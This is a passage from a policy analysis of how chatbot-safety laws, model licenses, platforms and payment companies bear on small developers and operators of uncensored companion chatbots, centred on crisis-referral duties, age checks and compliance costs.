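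The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. TechNet, a technology trade group, complains that this definition includes general-purpose assistants. If TechNet is right, the law could cover an unfiltered chatbot such as Venice even though nobody markets it as a companion.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they showed. The report can't include users' personal information, so a service that stores no conversations could comply by keeping a count. The law also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which is harder for a small team with only a list of keywords.

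New York's first companion law is similar. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (AGORA, 2025) applies to any person or business and requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal users and refer them to a crisis service. The state can seek up to $15,000 a day, so a developer that went 30 days without these measures could owe $450,000. But the law covers only systems that remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and sustain a personal dialogue. A companion that doesn't remember past conversations may therefore be exempt, even though its users have the same need for a crisis service.

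A company could comply with both laws without filtering violence, politics or sex for adult users, provided it dealt with suicide and self-harm and told people they were talking to a machine.

Both states added stricter rules for minors in the autumn of 2026. California's law is named after Adam Raine (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). Most of its duties start in July 2027, and much depends on whether an operator admits children (full text in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). An operator that does must assess the risks to them before releasing or substantially changing a chatbot. By default, it must limit children to an hour at a time and two hours a day. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in them.

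An adults-only app avoids those duties but still has to determine each user's age and publish its method. Determining age may be fairly cheap in California, where from 2027 parents can set an age bracket on a child's device, which the device then passes to apps (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). An operator can avoid checking ages by giving every user the protections meant for children, but that would ruin most companion apps for adults.

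New York's new law will be more expensive to follow. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). It bans 12 categories of chatbot feature for minors and for anyone whose age the operator hasn't checked. These include flattery, emotional appeals and any suggestion that the chatbot has a personal relationship with the user (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors*). Such features make up most of what a companion app sells.

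An operator can't take a user's word that she is an adult. It must offer at least two ways of checking, one of which doesn't depend on a government ID, and delete the information afterwards. Nomi's age check, which users could pass in 2025 by entering a false birth date, wouldn't meet this requirement. Users can't sue under this law, but the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy an algorithm trained on unlawfully obtained data.

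The law may cover general chatbots too. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the bill would cover every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface, and the final definition uses nearly the same words. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it was unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behavior begins. A small developer would need a lawyer to work that out, and even the lawyer may not be able to.

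One of New York's bans could interfere with a safeguard. It covers the use of information about a user's mental health that the chatbot obtained more than 12 hours earlier. A companion app that stops sending unprompted messages for a week after someone mentions suicide might therefore break the law if the operator hasn't checked that person's age. California avoids this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety from its limits on memory.

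California's 2026 law deletes the earlier law's duties toward known minors, such as reminders to take a break, but most of the replacements don't start until July 2027. If the deletion takes effect in January, as is usual for California laws, neither the old duties nor most of the new ones will apply for six months.

LaCasse counted 12 states with some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026. A small company could write different rules for each state, but showing a crisis line to every user who mentions suicide would be simpler.

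### Images, CSAM and rules abroad

American law requires an online service of any size to report CSAM to NCMEC once it learns of it. For a first deliberate failure to report, the maximum fine is $850,000 for a service with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for a smaller one, which is still too much for a company with two employees. The law doesn't require services to search for CSAM, so an operator that can't see its users' requests will seldom have anything to report.

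The Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images also applies to platforms of any size, but only if users post content on them. The deadline probably doesn't apply to an image generator that shows each picture only to the person who requested it. Minnesota's ban on undressing tools would cover such a generator, but an appeals court has put the ban on hold.

Publishers of uncensored models are also largely free of the European Union's AI Act. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a publisher could make a model far more willing to give dangerous answers without taking on any of these duties.

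Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required operators in Europe to tell people that they are talking to an AI system. The act is also more lenient than most laws toward small firms that break it. Its main fines are capped at a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones.

Britain's Online Safety Act sets a maximum fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so even a tiny company could in theory be fined £18 million. Actual fines have been much smaller. In November 2025, Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran an undressing website, £50,000 for lacking age checks.

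The British law covers an app that lets users publish chatbot characters for one another, but it may not cover a chatbot that only talks privately to one person. The government announced in February 2026 that it would close this gap. The law's rules for pornography services also exclude purely written erotica, so a companion app could become subject to them by adding pictures.

Since March 2026, Australia's codes have required companion apps to keep minors away from sexual and self-harm content, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The regulator, eSafety, has already questioned Nomi, so small companies can't count on escaping its attention.

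Frontier-safety laws are the main rules that don't bind smaller developers. New York's RAISE Act will require safety plans and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). Those duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A volunteer who strips the refusals from a large company's open-weight model doesn't have to write a safety plan, even though the altered model is more dangerous than the original.

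### Licenses, hosts, app stores and payment companies

The first private contract that binds a smaller developer is the base model's license, and it has had little visible effect. Meta's license for Llama 2 forbids using the model, or letting others use it, to promote suicide or self-harm. The Hugging Face page for an older Dolphin model, *dphn/dolphin-2.2-70b*, says the model is based on Llama 2 and suitable for commercial use, but doesn't mention those restrictions. An operator who read only that page could break Meta's terms without knowing they existed.

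Lin and colleagues traced websites to 98 open-weight uncensored models and found that the sites were using at least 25.5% of them, or about 25, in ways that violated the models' licenses. Enforcing a license depends on its owner finding the violation and thinking it worth a lawsuit, and suing a two-person company is unlikely to win much money. Some licenses also allow almost any use, including the one under which Mistral released the 24B model that Venice altered.

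Hugging Face can act faster than a court, but according to Lin and colleagues, it doesn't check for uncensored models before people publish them and acts only after a user reports one. It has since changed its terms in response to concerns from eSafety, the Australian regulator, which announced the change in November 2025. The terms now require everyone who uploads a model, including small developers outside Australia, to take steps to prevent its use for making child sexual exploitation material. The change doesn't ban uncensored text models, which have continued to multiply.

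App stores have been less demanding. Google bases its age ratings on a questionnaire that developers fill in, so a wrong answer can give an adults-only app like Nomi a rating of 12 and over. The Conversation reports that Nomi disappeared from the store for European users in 2024, when the EU's AI Act came into effect. None of the act's duties applied until the following year, so the law didn't yet require Nomi's removal, though the timing suggests a connection. Europeans could still use Nomi in a web browser.

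Payment companies have changed behavior the most. In the spring of 2025, under pressure from its payment processors, Civitai banned some extreme sexual content and then all models designed to reproduce a real person's likeness. It deleted at least 50,000 models under the likeness ban. Civitai also cited new laws, so the payment companies may not have been the only cause. But they could threaten its income within weeks, while a prosecution would have taken years.

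The Civitai case also shows how indiscriminate this pressure is. Civitai told users that its card processor would stop serving it on 23 May anyway, because the processor no longer wanted customers that allowed explicit AI-generated content. Such content includes pictures of invented adults, which harm no depicted person. A card company has little reason to distinguish these from abusive pictures, since both earn it a small fee and put its reputation at risk. Venice is less exposed to this pressure because it also takes cryptocurrency.

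Insurers could apply similar pressure by charging more to companies without safeguards, but so far they seem to prefer to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A small operator whose policy contains such an exclusion may have to pay a claim itself. There appears to be no public example of an insurer requiring an unfiltered service to add a helpline.

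### Warnings, liability caps and missing logs

Small publishers and operators often deal with these risks by writing a disclaimer. Dolphin's page, for example, includes advice to add an "alignment layer", but nobody checks whether operators do, and the people who talk to the model in an app will probably never see the page.

Nomi's terms limit the company's liability for harm caused by its AI to $100, The Conversation reports. Under California's first companion law, a Californian could win at least $1,000 for a single violation. The cap is weakest where the law requires a safeguard, because California generally doesn't let a company use a contract to excuse itself for breaking the law. New York's new law voids any contract term that tries to waive or hinder its enforcement.

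A liability cap can't bind people who never agreed to it, such as a woman whose photograph somebody else uploaded. Its main effect may be to discourage people from making claims. A bereaved father who reads that he can recover at most $100 may never call a lawyer who would tell him otherwise.

Keeping no logs is a more defensible habit, given what the data breach at Muah.AI did to its users. It also leaves the operator with little to hand over in a lawsuit. California's 2026 law requires companies that admit children to keep certain records. Once such a company has warned a parent about a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, or learns that a child has died or been seriously hurt because of the conversations, it must keep any record showing the risk for at least three years. It is unclear whether the law requires a service that keeps no records to start making them.

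Fewer than half of the companion apps that Brewster's team tested had a published policy on self-harm. No one appears to have surveyed how many operators who build on uncensored models add the safeguards that publishers recommend. A researcher could start by typing one sentence about suicide into each of the 52 websites that Lin and colleagues found and recording which ones showed a helpline.

### From an uploaded model to a user in crisis

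In a hypothetical case, a volunteer retrains an open-weight model so that it rarely refuses and uploads it to Hugging Face with a warning like Dolphin's. Two friends download it, give it a name and a personality, and sell it as a companion app for $10 a month. One night a 30-year-old woman in New York tells the companion that she doesn't want to be alive in the morning.

Several people could have prepared for that message. The costs below are rough estimates.

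| Who | What they could do | Cost | What requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The volunteer | Keep refusals for suicide methods, and warn operators | Some extra training examples and a paragraph of text | Perhaps the original model's license |
| Hugging Face | Ask for a clearer warning, or remove the model after a complaint | Staff time for each report | Its own policy, if the model breaks it |
| The app store and card processor | Ask to see a crisis response before accepting the app | One more question on a form | No law or contract that clearly applies |
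| The two friends | Detect the message, show a crisis line, and block suicide methods | A few days' work and a small computing bill | New York's companion law, and California's for users there |

When she presses send, only the friends' software can help, because the volunteer doesn't know the app exists, Hugging Face saw a download months ago, and the friends are asleep. New York requires the app to make reasonable efforts to recognize what she has written and refer her to a service such as 988, the American crisis line, but it doesn't require the friends to have somebody awake.

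The friends could use Llama Guard, a free classifier from Meta whose categories include suicide and self-harm, instead of building a detector from scratch. It can run on their own machines, so the conversation needn't go to another company. They would still have to test it on how their users talk. The app could then show her the crisis line and let the companion keep talking to her.

If the friends skipped all this, New York could seek up to $15,000 for each day the app ran without a protocol. If she lived in California and was harmed as a result, she or her family might sue, and neither Dolphin's warning nor a $100 cap would be much of a defense. But the friends may have no savings or insurance, in which case the family could win and collect almost nothing, and the prospect of a lawsuit would deter the friends less than it would a company with more assets.

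The friends would have more legal duties if the user were 15 and their app admitted children. From July 2027, if they determine that a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, California will require them either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that might endanger the child, or to give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Even an adults-only app will need a proper age check for its users in New York from January.

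The law is unsettled on whether the volunteer would owe the family anything. The companion laws cover people who make an app available to users, which doesn't obviously include someone who uploads a file. The lawsuit against Stability AI may show whether courts will hold a publisher responsible under older product law.

The volunteer could still publish a tested crisis detector and a ready-made helpline message alongside the weights without restricting the model. Telling operators to write their own alignment layer leaves each of them to solve the same problem, and the operators who most need help are the least likely to do it.

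### Whether compliance favors large firms

American Innovators Network, a group representing startups, opposed California's child-safety bill, arguing that risk assessments and audits would cost small companies disproportionately. The arithmetic supports this. A risk assessment that cost $30,000 would come to $3 per user for an app with 10,000 users and three cents per user for one with a million. The larger company probably also has lawyers who can read a dozen state laws, while the smaller company's founder has to take time away from writing code to read them herself.

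OpenAI's support for the law makes the complaint more plausible. The bill drew on a ballot measure that OpenAI had proposed with Common Sense Media, and a company that helps design a rule is unlikely to choose one it can't afford. But large firms didn't all support the bill. TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it, and so did a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, partly because it overlapped with the previous year's law.

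California's legislators then eased the requirements. The version the startups criticized in July required risk assessments and independent audits every year. The final law requires an assessment only before a new or substantially changed chatbot goes on sale, and lets one assessment cover several similar chatbots. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. Adults-only companion apps, including most of those that advertise a lack of filters, don't need assessments or audits.

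After those changes, the objection is strongest against New York's law on minors. Its categories are so vague that a startup can't be sure what they cover, and a mistake can cost $25,000. The objection is weak against the duty to show a crisis line, because a notice costs little and a suicidal person is in as much danger on an app with 500 users as on one with 500 million. A state could make that duty cheaper to meet by publishing a standard crisis protocol, with sample messages and test conversations, and treating any small operator that used it properly as compliant.
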